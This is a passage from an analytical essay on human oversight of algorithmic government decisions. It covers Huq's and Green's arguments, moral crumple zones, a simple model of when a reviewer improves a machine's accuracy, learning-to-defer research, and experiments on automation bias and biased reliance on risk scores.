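Huq finds that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. On accuracy, American courts do not promise each person a correct decision, only a process that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases. Where people and machine-learning tools can do the same task, Huq expects the tools to make fewer errors than most people. That claim depends on measurements from courts and clinics. If he is right, a right to accuracy may even weigh against having a human decide. Some lawyers go further and propose a duty to automate wherever machines do better.

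Errors may also fall more heavily on one racial group than another. Huq takes this seriously but denies that returning to human decisions would solve it. Mathematicians have shown that the common measures of the false alarm rate cannot all be equal between groups at once. People face the same problem, and if they are less accurate than machines, they also make more errors.

Huq limits his claim to decisions that officials make in large numbers and with enough past data, such as those on welfare, bail and hiring. He excludes many matters that now go to trial. He also accepts that current tools mostly find correlations and so are unsuited to questions about causes or values. These limits matter for benefits. An auditor can count the errors in deciding whether a claimant's income is too high to qualify, because that question has a right answer, but whether her situation amounts to hardship is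 partly a moral question. A system trained to predict past officers' decisions can reproduce their standards, but high accuracy would not show that those standards were fair.

Huq also questions what a right to a human decision would mean in practice, since people design and train every system and every machine decision therefore already has a human element. To have any content, the right must require a person to be involved after the system has classified the claimant. Huq doubts that this timing matters morally, but the housing case suggests that it can matter in practice. The programmer had never heard of the claimant and could not know that her December pay was unusual, but an officer who reviews the case afterwards can ask her.

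Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he warns that individual appeals can add errors. If wealthy parents challenge low grades that their children deserved, human reviewers may wrongly raise some of them. He therefore wants any review to cover the tool's overall performance as well as single cases. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarizes his position as a call for better decisions, whether they come from people or machines.

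But an overall review may not help the individual, as Huq's own opening example shows. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only because one person looked into the result. An audit might have measured how often the tool made such mistakes, but it would not necessarily have identified Taylor's case as one of them.

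### Answerability and the moral crumple zone

A person can explain a decision to a tribunal and lose her job over a bad one, and a program cannot. This is a reason to have someone who answers for each decision, but it does not require that her judgement determine the outcome. Making her answer for a decision that her judgement did not determine can be unfair to her.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines several well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to the accident takes the blame, which protects the technology, even though she had little control over it. An Observer column republished on the blog Memex cites the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver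 in an Uber car as examples.

Green describes a similar case in which Detroit police arrested a Black man solely because a facial recognition system had matched him incorrectly. The three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Because the chief and the companies chose to put the system into use, Green holds them more responsible than the officers.

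Green does accept that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, so the chief's criticism was partly fair, but it should not have decided who was to blame. Green would not excuse operators completely, but he would reduce their share of the blame if the agency should not have used the system or could not reasonably expect them to catch its errors.

The benefits officer with ninety files has a stronger excuse than the detective. Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, suggest asking which options someone in her position had, what data she saw, whether she had enough time, and how much liability came with the decision. If she saw only a yearly total and had five minutes, she could hardly have discovered the December overtime. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control,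 and urges lawmakers to assign responsibility without making that person a scapegoat.

Managers can also benefit from the ambiguity. Green gives the example of the Austrian employment service, which uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers receive. The service praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision, but when the public raised concerns, it called the output a "second opinion" that a person had to review. This allowed the service to credit the algorithm for good results and hold its staff responsible for bad ones.

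### Institutional oversight

Green rejects the choice between trusting the official and trusting the machine. He examined 41 policies from several countries that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms, and found two flaws. Most of the available evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight described in the policies, and the promise of oversight makes a faulty system look safe enough to use. He argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only because staff will override it often, the agency should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

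Green also finds a contradiction in the policies, which he illustrates with *State v. Loomis* (2016). In that case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as it did not determine the sentence. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that never does is useless.

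Green's alternative is institutional oversight, under which an agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate before using it. Some uses, including facial recognition by police, would be banned however accurate they became. For the rest, whether an algorithm is appropriate would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is, as judged by open and rigorous tests of its accuracy and fairness.

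| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, alone or with limited supervision | People decide; the algorithm has a part only if research shows that it helps |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide; the algorithm has a part only if research shows that it helps | People decide alone |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency must also show that the combination works. Green recommends laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will use the system, and continued monitoring after it goes live. Finally, the agency publishes its case, and the public or an elected body has to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology. City departments must report on the proposed uses and effects, and the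 council discusses the report in public before it votes.

This process would make agency leaders answer for choosing the system. But public approval does not guarantee a good choice. According to Huq, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective tool for locating defective water pipes in 2018 because of community pressure. The people who then chose where to dig found defective pipes far less often. Voters can also approve a bad system, since benefit claimants are a minority and most voters will never receive a refusal letter.

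### Whether single cases still need a reviewer

Even a well-chosen system makes mistakes. Suppose a council approves an income calculator after tests show that 2 per cent of its refusals are wrong. If the agency issues 10,000 refusals in a year, about 200 of them are mistaken, and the council's approval does not show which ones. Green says that simply removing human oversight is "certainly not" the answer, and his table allows supervision even where the algorithm does most of the work.

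An officer could look for the 200 by checking all 10,000 refusals before they go out, but if she has only the machine's data, this is the task Bainbridge called impossible. She could instead hear only the claimants who object. They can tell her, for example, that the December pay included overtime.

Green is also sceptical of appeals. They put the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to object, and a remedy can be slow. He expects that reviewers will not improve most decisions, because people are bad at judging algorithmic output. This last argument is weaker when a claimant brings a new payslip, because the officer then has to judge the payslip rather than the algorithm's output.

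Huq's warning about appeals still applies. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 claimants object, 100 of whom were wrongly refused. The officer corrects 90 of those refusals, but she also grants benefit to 120 of the other 400, none of whom qualify. Total errors rise from 200 to 230. Her work may still have been worthwhile, because the errors differ in seriousness. The agency can try to recover money it should not have paid, but it may be unable to undo an eviction that followed a wrongful refusal. To judge her work, the agency would have to decide how many mistaken payments it would accept to prevent one mistaken refusal.

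Institutional oversight does not remove the need for a reviewer, but she no longer has to make a bad system acceptable and can concentrate on people with something to add. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes debates about oversight for usually focusing on the professional who uses the system and neglecting whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. An appeal that can actually reverse the refusal would partly address this criticism, if the refusal letter gives the grounds and explains how to object.

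### What a person in the loop is for

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies several purposes for involving a person besides correcting errors, and a person can serve one purpose well and another badly.

A reviewer can correct a system's decisions by fixing a factual mistake, adapting a general rule to an unusual situation, or counteracting bias. In a resilience role, she takes over or shuts the system down when it fails. An officer who misses small errors in individual files might still notice that the system has refused every claimant since Tuesday. To notice this and act on it, she needs to see results across files and have the authority to stop the refusal letters.

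An officer whose role is to justify an automated decision gives reasons that make it more acceptable to the people it affects, but she may invent them. If she knows only that the system's output was "refuse", her explanation may be plausible but false, and the claimant will then prepare an appeal against the wrong reason.

A human in a dignitary role is there to protect the claimant from being treated as a mere object of processing. An officer who listens for twenty minutes may do this by taking the claimant's account seriously, even if the refusal stands. But if nothing the claimant says could change the result, the conversation is not a real hearing.

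A person in an accountability role answers for the decision. She can do this without catching a single error, so the role can easily become a moral crumple zone. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that pressure for speed makes this more likely. Officials who are short of time come to rely on the system, and they remain responsible on paper but lose the practical ability to exercise that responsibility.

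Crootof and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should specify which role they want a person to play, and should regulate the person and machine together instead of carelessly adding a person to the system. They reject Licklider's kind of division of labour, which engineers call "MABA-MABA" ("men are better at, machines are better at"). An agency that follows their advice would write a different job description for each role. An officer who corrects errors needs the payslips and time to read them, and her manager should count the errors she catches. An officer who answers for the refusals needs the power to hold them back.

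## When a human reviewer improves a machine's decisions: a simple model

An officer who catches many of a system's errors can still make its decisions worse overall, because she will also overturn some correct ones. For yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, simple algebra shows when her corrections outnumber the errors she introduces.

### The review condition

Suppose a system decides whether each housing claimant's income is over the limit, and is right with probability *a*. An officer reviews every output, overriding a wrong one with probability *h* and a right one with probability *f*. Since there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it, and overriding a right output always creates an error.

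The right decisions after review are the right outputs she left alone plus the wrong outputs she overrode:

accuracy after review = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

This is higher than the machine's own accuracy only if (1 − a)h is larger than af, or in other words if

h/f > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs for each wrong one. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, it produces nine right outputs for each error, so the officer must be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

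The figures for the housing office in this section are illustrative. Suppose the officer reviews 10,000 cases and overrides 60 per cent of wrong outputs and 5 per cent of right ones. She is then twelve times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

| | Machine right in 90% of cases | Machine right in 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors | 1,000 | 500 |
| Errors she corrects | 600 | 300 |
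| Right decisions she spoils | 450 | 475 |
| Accuracy after review | 91.5% | 93.25% |

The officer reviews both machines' decisions in the same way, but she improves the results of the machine that is 90 per cent accurate and worsens those of the machine that is 95 per cent accurate. The more accurate machine leaves her fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake. Her review improves the results only when the machine's accuracy is below about 92.3 per cent.

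Equivalently, review raises accuracy only if more than half of her overrides are right. With the 90 per cent machine, 600 of her 1,050 overrides are right, but with the 95 per cent machine only 300 of 775 are. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this requirement "Human Correction". They prove that when the machine is more accurate than the person alone, this requirement is necessary and sufficient for synergy, provided that the final decision follows any answer on which the two agree.

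If the officer is more accurate than the machine, she can pass the test and still decide less accurately than she would alone. For example, she might be right in 94 per cent of cases by herself, but only 91.5 per cent when she starts from the machine's output. If the machine is more accurate, she could copy its output, and *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then take part at all, unless there are ethical or legal reasons.

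Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven medical data sets in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and then gave a final answer. Synergy appeared in three, and in the other four the machine was more accurate than the clinicians. This fits the finding in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) that combinations tend to lose accuracy when the machine is more accurate than the people. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine discourages people from correcting it.

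Their counts don't always support that explanation. Radiologists classifying knee scans overrode 66 per cent of their machine's errors, while endoscopists diagnosing colorectal lesions overrode only 42 per cent. But the radiologists also overrode 20 per cent of the correct outputs, compared with about 5.5 per cent for the endoscopists. As a result, the radiologists were less accurate than their machine, at 77 per cent against 80, while the endoscopists were more accurate than theirs, at 80 per cent against 73.

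### How readily the reviewer objects

Signal detection theory describes how an observer decides whether a faint signal is present. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study oversight. For a reviewer, the signal is a machine error, so *h* is her hit rate and *f* is her false-alarm rate.

The theory separates the officer's sensitivity (how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she objects). In simple versions, the strength of the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, one for right outputs and one for wrong ones. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives the usual measure of sensitivity, d′ = z(h) − z(f), where z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The officer's sensitivity is about 1.9, and she can demand more or less evidence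 before objecting without changing it. With the 95 per cent machine and 10,000 cases, the results would be roughly as follows.

| Evidence she demands | Right outputs overridden (f) | Wrong outputs overridden (h) | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1% | 33% | 167 | 95 | 95.7% |
| Moderate | 5% | 60% | 300 | 475 | 93.25% |
| Weak | 20% | 85% | 427 | 1,900 | 80.3% |

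The officer who demands strong evidence misses two thirds of the errors, but she is the only one who improves on the machine. If a manager reacts to a scandal by telling staff to challenge the system more often, accuracy could therefore fall even though the officers would catch more errors.

### When errors have different costs

Accuracy treats all errors as equally serious and the officer's time as free. Let B be the value of correcting an error, C the loss from spoiling a right decision, and k the cost of reviewing one case. Review is then worthwhile if

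(1 − a)hB > afC + k

Suppose B and C are both $1,000. With the 90 per cent machine, the officer's corrections are worth an average of $60 per case and her mistakes cost $45, so review is worthwhile only if it costs less than $15 per case, which may not cover a phone call to the claimant.

As with appeals, review can be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy. Suppose all 10,000 cases are refusals by the machine that is 95 per cent accurate. If we ignore the officer's time, her 300 corrections outweigh her 475 mistakes when correcting a wrongful refusal is worth more than about 1.6 times the loss from a mistaken payment. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* makes a similar argument about software that flags possible errors in dispensing pills. A false alarm causes a minor disruption, whereas a missed error can leave a patient with the wrong medicine, so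 the software should flag readily.

### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

Many systems produce a confidence score for each output, so the agency can send the officer only the cases with low scores. Suppose it uses the 90 per cent machine and sends her the 2,000 cases with the lowest scores, which contain 700 of the 1,000 errors. She corrects 420 errors and spoils 65 of the 1,300 right decisions, so overall accuracy rises to 93.55 per cent. This is about two points higher than if she reviewed every case, and she reviews only a fifth as many.

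The improvement comes from leaving the other 8,000 cases alone. They contain only 300 errors. If she had reviewed them, she would have corrected 180 of those errors but changed 385 correct decisions to wrong ones. In the doubtful cases the machine is right only 65 per cent of the time, so for her review to reduce errors, she needs to be about twice as likely to override a wrong output as a right one.

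However, the machine's confidence does not show whether the officer would do any better. A case may be hard for both, for example because the claimant's employer has filed no records. Learning to defer trains a system to choose which cases to hand over, using past cases that include both the expert's answer and the right one. Campagner and colleagues trace the formal study of this approach to work by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018.

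*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) tested a learned rule for handing cases to an expert, using images from 100 categories. The expert was simulated, and was right 94 per cent of the time on the categories it knew and guessed on the rest. When it knew between 30 and 90 categories, the learned rule was on average 1.6 percentage points more accurate than a rule based on confidence scores. Real officers' strengths are unlikely to have such sharp boundaries, so they would be harder to learn. An earlier training method failed in this kind of test because it never deferred. The machine's error on its training examples fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same, so handing over a case appeared to bring no benefit.

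More recently, Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, trained a system to choose both which expert gets a case and what information that expert receives, taking into account a fee for each. A housing agency might use this to decide whether to send a case to a senior officer, or to a junior one along with a recent payslip.

Under deferral, the officer decides the case herself instead of reviewing the machine's answer. In the 2,000 doubtful cases, review produces 1,655 right decisions, or about 83 per cent. Full deferral would be better only if she got more than that right without the machine's output.

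### When synergy is possible

If the officer and the machine each state how sure they are, following whichever is surer can lead to worse decisions than following the less accurate of the two every time. This can happen even if both are perfectly calibrated, which means that they are right in 95 per cent of the cases where they claim to be 95 per cent sure. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that the same is true of any fixed rule for combining the officer's and the machine's stated probabilities into a yes or no, unless the rule essentially always follows the same one.

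Suppose the machine gives 95 per cent confidence to each of 1,000 refusals, and 50 are wrong. The officer objects to 60. If she has good information, perhaps 45 of those 60 are wrong. If she has misunderstood a rule about overtime, perhaps none are. The machine reports the same confidence either way, so the agency can learn whom to believe only from a record of past disagreements and their outcomes. Learning to defer needs the same kind of record.

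The theorem allows one exception. One party can safely make the decisions while the other overrides them only when certain, provided that this certainty is always justified. In the review model, this means that *f* is zero, so any correction is a gain. An officer who overrides the 95 per cent machine only when the file contains another person's payslip might catch just 10 per cent of its errors, but she would still raise accuracy to 95.5 per cent.

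Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, study when synergy, which they call complementarity, is possible. They divide cases into types and assume that for each type, the combined error lies between the person's and the machine's. Under that assumption, complementarity is impossible if one party is at least as good as the other on every type, or if the person gives the machine's advice the same weight in every case.

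In their example, doctors grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5 in two equally common types of patient. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the machine by 0.50. Their combined error depends on which type of patient each grades more accurately, and on when the doctor trusts her own grade over the machine's. Where figures are given in pairs, there is one for each type of patient.

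| Situation | Doctor's error | Machine's error | Weight on doctor | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor trusts herself where she is worse | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Doctor trusts herself where she is better | 1.00 and 0.50 | 0.35 and 0.65 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same weights, but their strengths differ more | 1.15 and 0.35 | 0.20 and 0.80 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.45 |

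Only the last combination beats the machine. In general, a combination does so when the covariance between the weight on the person and the machine's relative weakness exceeds the gap in average error multiplied by the average weight on the person. That is, the person must rely on herself more where the machine is unusually weak, by enough to make up for being worse on average. In the example, the covariance must exceed 0.125, and it is 0.10 in the middle row and 0.175 in the last.

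Complementarity makes decisions less fair. Donahue and colleagues show that when it occurs, the person using the machine does no better than they did alone on at least one type of case. In the last row, the doctor's error on the second type rises from 0.35 to 0.46 once she uses the machine. If the types were salaried claimants and claimants with irregular pay, an agency could report higher overall accuracy while making more mistakes about one of the two groups.

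Under the model's assumption, the combined error must lie between the machine's and the officer's. This rules out cases where the officer telephones the claimant and learns something that makes the combined result better than either could manage alone.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much people's errors differ from those of machines. They had 145 people and five image-recognition programs classify distorted pictures of animals and objects. The correlation between a person's and a program's underlying scores was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. A person paired with a program could therefore beat two people or two programs, but only if the person and the program were similarly accurate. Asking people to rate their confidence as low, medium or high also made the combination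 more accurate.

In that study, a statistical model combined the answers, using past cases to learn how much to trust each party. An officer has to do this in her head. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that the theoretical analysis by Steyvers and colleagues assumes the model's parameters are known, and argues that uncertainty about them can make complementarity harder to achieve.

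*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that advice can never harm a perfectly rational decision-maker, who knows how her information overlaps with the machine's and discounts the advice accordingly. This seems more optimistic than Peng and colleagues' result, but the two are compatible because Peng and colleagues do not assume that knowledge. A real officer may treat the machine's agreement as independent confirmation even when both have used the same tax record.

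### Where the model breaks down

Shared information is also a problem for the review condition, which assumes that *h* is the same for every error. If 400 of the machine's 1,000 errors come from outdated tax records that the officer also relies on, more time and effort will not help her find them. Improving the machine can then lower *h*. If an upgrade removes 500 errors, all among the 600 she used to catch, she can catch only 100 of the remaining 500, and *h* falls from 60 to 20 per cent. The earlier comparison between the two machines kept *h* fixed, so it probably overstated the benefit of reviewing the better one.

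Selective review fails when the machine reports high confidence in a wrong decision. Nothing in the formula that multiplied December's pay by twelve would have marked the result as doubtful, so the officer would never have seen the warehouse worker's refusal. If confidence were unrelated to error, the 2,000 selected cases would contain only 200 errors. She would correct 120 of them but overturn 90 correct decisions, and accuracy would rise only to 90.3 per cent.

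Both rates also change with working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives the example of software that evaluates job applicants, where errors may go undetected because there are many applicants and little time to check them. An officer with 2,000 cases instead of 10,000 may read more carefully and catch more errors, but she may also override more correct outputs if she knows the cases are doubtful. Reviewers may not notice when the machine changes. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians worked with a program that became steadily less reliable, and only one in eight reported the decline without prompting. An agency therefore has to measure *h* and *f* in its own office, and measure them again when the system or the workload changes.

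Some decisions, such as whether a claimant's situation amounts to hardship, have no agreed right answer, so nobody can count the errors. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) discusses a hiring system that selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's selection rate is 75 per cent of the men's. This may count as evidence of unfairness under a standard chosen by the system's provider, but the overseer or her supervisor will often have to judge whether it is unfair. If she changes the list, whether her override corrects the decision or spoils it depends on the standard used.

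## Experiments on people who decide with machine advice

In an experiment, the researcher knows the right answers and can choose when the machine will be wrong, so they can measure how often people override right outputs and how often they override wrong ones. The review condition depends on these two rates. To tell whether adding a person improved the decisions, the researcher also has to measure how well the machine does alone, which many researchers don't do.

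### Two meta-analyses

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published one covering 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, which yielded 370 effect sizes. Each experiment reported how people did alone, how the AI did alone, and how the two did together. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the exercise in October 2026 for generative AI, which writes text or produces images. That analysis covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, and almost none of its studies appeared in the earlier one.

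Both analyses use Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are, with a small correction for small samples. Suppose officers working alone get an average of 70 out of 100 test cases right, and officers with a machine get 75. If the standard deviation is 10 cases, g is about 0.5. A negative g means that the combination did worse. Because g has no units, researchers can pool experiments that measured accuracy with others that measured speed or quality, but they can't convert the pooled figure into a number of wrongful refusals.

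| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Effect sizes behind the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

Both analyses therefore found augmentation but no synergy on average. People did better with AI than without it, but usually worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

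The 2026 figure for synergy comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers had not tested the AI alone. Those who did may have chosen different kinds of task, so the figure may not hold for the other studies. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank from −0.35 to −0.20. In both analyses, the figures for augmentation showed signs of publication bias, which occurs when studies with favourable results are more likely to be published.

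Results also varied widely. In both analyses, more than nine tenths of the variation reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance in who took part, so the average result is a poor forecast for any particular office.

The 2026 analysis also depended on AI agents, which searched for papers, decided which ones qualified and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A second agent, built on another company's model, checked further samples and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it examined. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that these checks were small and that models from different companies may make the same mistakes.

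The older analysis is probably the better guide for automated governance because the newer one excluded simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, which include many risk scores and benefit formulas.

### Who is better alone

The 2024 analysis found that combining people with AI produced synergy in experiments where the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46) and a loss in those where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

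Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people's overrides reduced the number of correct answers by a net four per hundred. With the birds, overrides increased it by a net 17, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred images. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject well are also better at telling when to trust themselves. The experiment did not test this hypothesis separately, but the results are consistent with it. Agencies usually buy a system because they expect it to outperform their staff, but human review tended to lower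 performance when the AI outperformed people.

In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, as an official does when granting or refusing a benefit, human and machine together did worse than the better of the two alone (effect size −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text, they did somewhat better (+0.19), but this gain rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance.

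In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The 2026 analysis had more such experiments, and both augmentation and synergy were greater in them. A housing office could divide the work this way by having the system calculate income and an officer judge hardship, with neither checking the other's part. But the researchers did not assign tasks to the two arrangements at random. Tasks that are easy to divide may suit AI better, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled experiments to find out.

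### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation. In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues studied it in people flying a simulator. Researchers have since distinguished errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. A benefits officer makes the first kind of error if she overlooks a missing payment that the system did not flag, and the second if she approves the system's mistaken refusal.

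*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and used the standard categories to rate how suspicious each image looked. For each mammogram, they saw a suggestion from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next forty were wrong.

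| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions, but even the most experienced group was right less than half the time when the system was wrong. All three groups also disagreed with about a fifth of the right suggestions. For the set of forty, these rates imply that the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62 per cent of the time and the very experienced ones about 71 per cent, compared with 70 per cent for someone who copied every suggestion.

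These figures compare mammograms that had correct suggestions with different mammograms that had wrong ones. They do not show how the same radiologists would have rated the twelve mammograms with wrong suggestions if they had seen no suggestion. Those twelve may have been harder to read, but that is unlikely to explain a fall of sixty percentage points. The effect may still differ in size in a clinic, because the system was simulated and was wrong on 30 per cent of the forty images.

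*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 with them. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. The false marks clearly misled the inexperienced readers. The result for the very experienced readers is encouraging, but it is based on only 30 ratings.

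AI can also mislead readers by missing a cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the typical reader's sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. The researchers tracked where readers looked and found that they spent less time looking at the cancers in these cases. The AI's error therefore seems to have changed how readers searched as well as how they judged what they saw, and telling reviewers to think harder about the evidence will not help those who never looked at it.

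*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites earlier studies which found that complex tasks and time pressure may make people rely too much on a system, while having to answer to others makes them rely on it less. Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that users who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. An agency therefore has a practical reason to hold reviewers responsible, apart from assigning blame.

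### Risk scores and stereotypes

A reviewer may also treat the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested this for risk scores used before trial. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, read about defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial. Some participants also saw a risk score, and all had a financial incentive to report what they really thought.

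Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They also could not judge the score's accuracy or their own, so they had no sound basis for deciding when to override it. Green and Chen also found that seeing the scores led participants to predict higher risks for Black defendants and lower risks for white ones, a pattern they called a "disparate interaction". It can occur even with a score that treats both groups alike, for example if a participant accepts a high score for a Black defendant but lowers the same score for a white one.

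The scores also affected how participants used their predictions. *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Chen's NeurIPS summary of experiments on bail and lending, reports that participants became more averse to risk when they saw risk scores. Government Technology describes a later study by Green and Chen in which a similar shift made decisions harsher for Black defendants compared with white ones. Participants did not seem to notice that their thinking had changed. Green and Chen warn that a court could in effect adopt a stricter policy without anyone deciding to. *State v. Loomis* requires that a score not determine the sentence, but this gives little protection here because a judge may sincerely believe that the score made no difference.

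Online workers may be worse than judges at using advice. In the 2026 meta-analysis, participants recruited on websites for online workers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants did. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc came closer to studying government decision-makers, with three experiments in the Netherlands on predictions of teachers' performance.

The first experiment, with 605 participants, tested automation bias. Participants saw a prediction about a teacher that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, they also varied the teacher's ethnic background. They found selective adherence, in which people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype, such as a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from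 an ethnic minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference.

The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. This is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so the result could also be due to something else about the group. If they are right, the effect may fade as people forget the scandal.

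An agency could easily miss selective adherence in its records. Suppose officers override 10 per cent of refusals for both Dutch and immigrant claimants. If the system makes more mistakes about immigrants, officers would be correcting a smaller share of those mistakes. To detect this, the agency would have to measure the share of mistakes that officers correct for each group.

### Fair and unfair advice in hiring and lending

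Reviewers could still be useful if they noticed when a system was discriminating and stopped following it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in a large experiment, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany acted as applicants for jobs and loans. They had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They then received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back.

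The researchers trained models to predict from personal details who would do well at each task. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other details, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models used neither characteristic.

1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between two applicants twelve times. Roughly a third worked alone, a third received advice from a fair model, and a third from a generic one. Recruiters earned more if the applicant they chose had solved more sums, and bankers received whatever their chosen applicant had repaid. The researchers told participants who received advice which kind of model they were using, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

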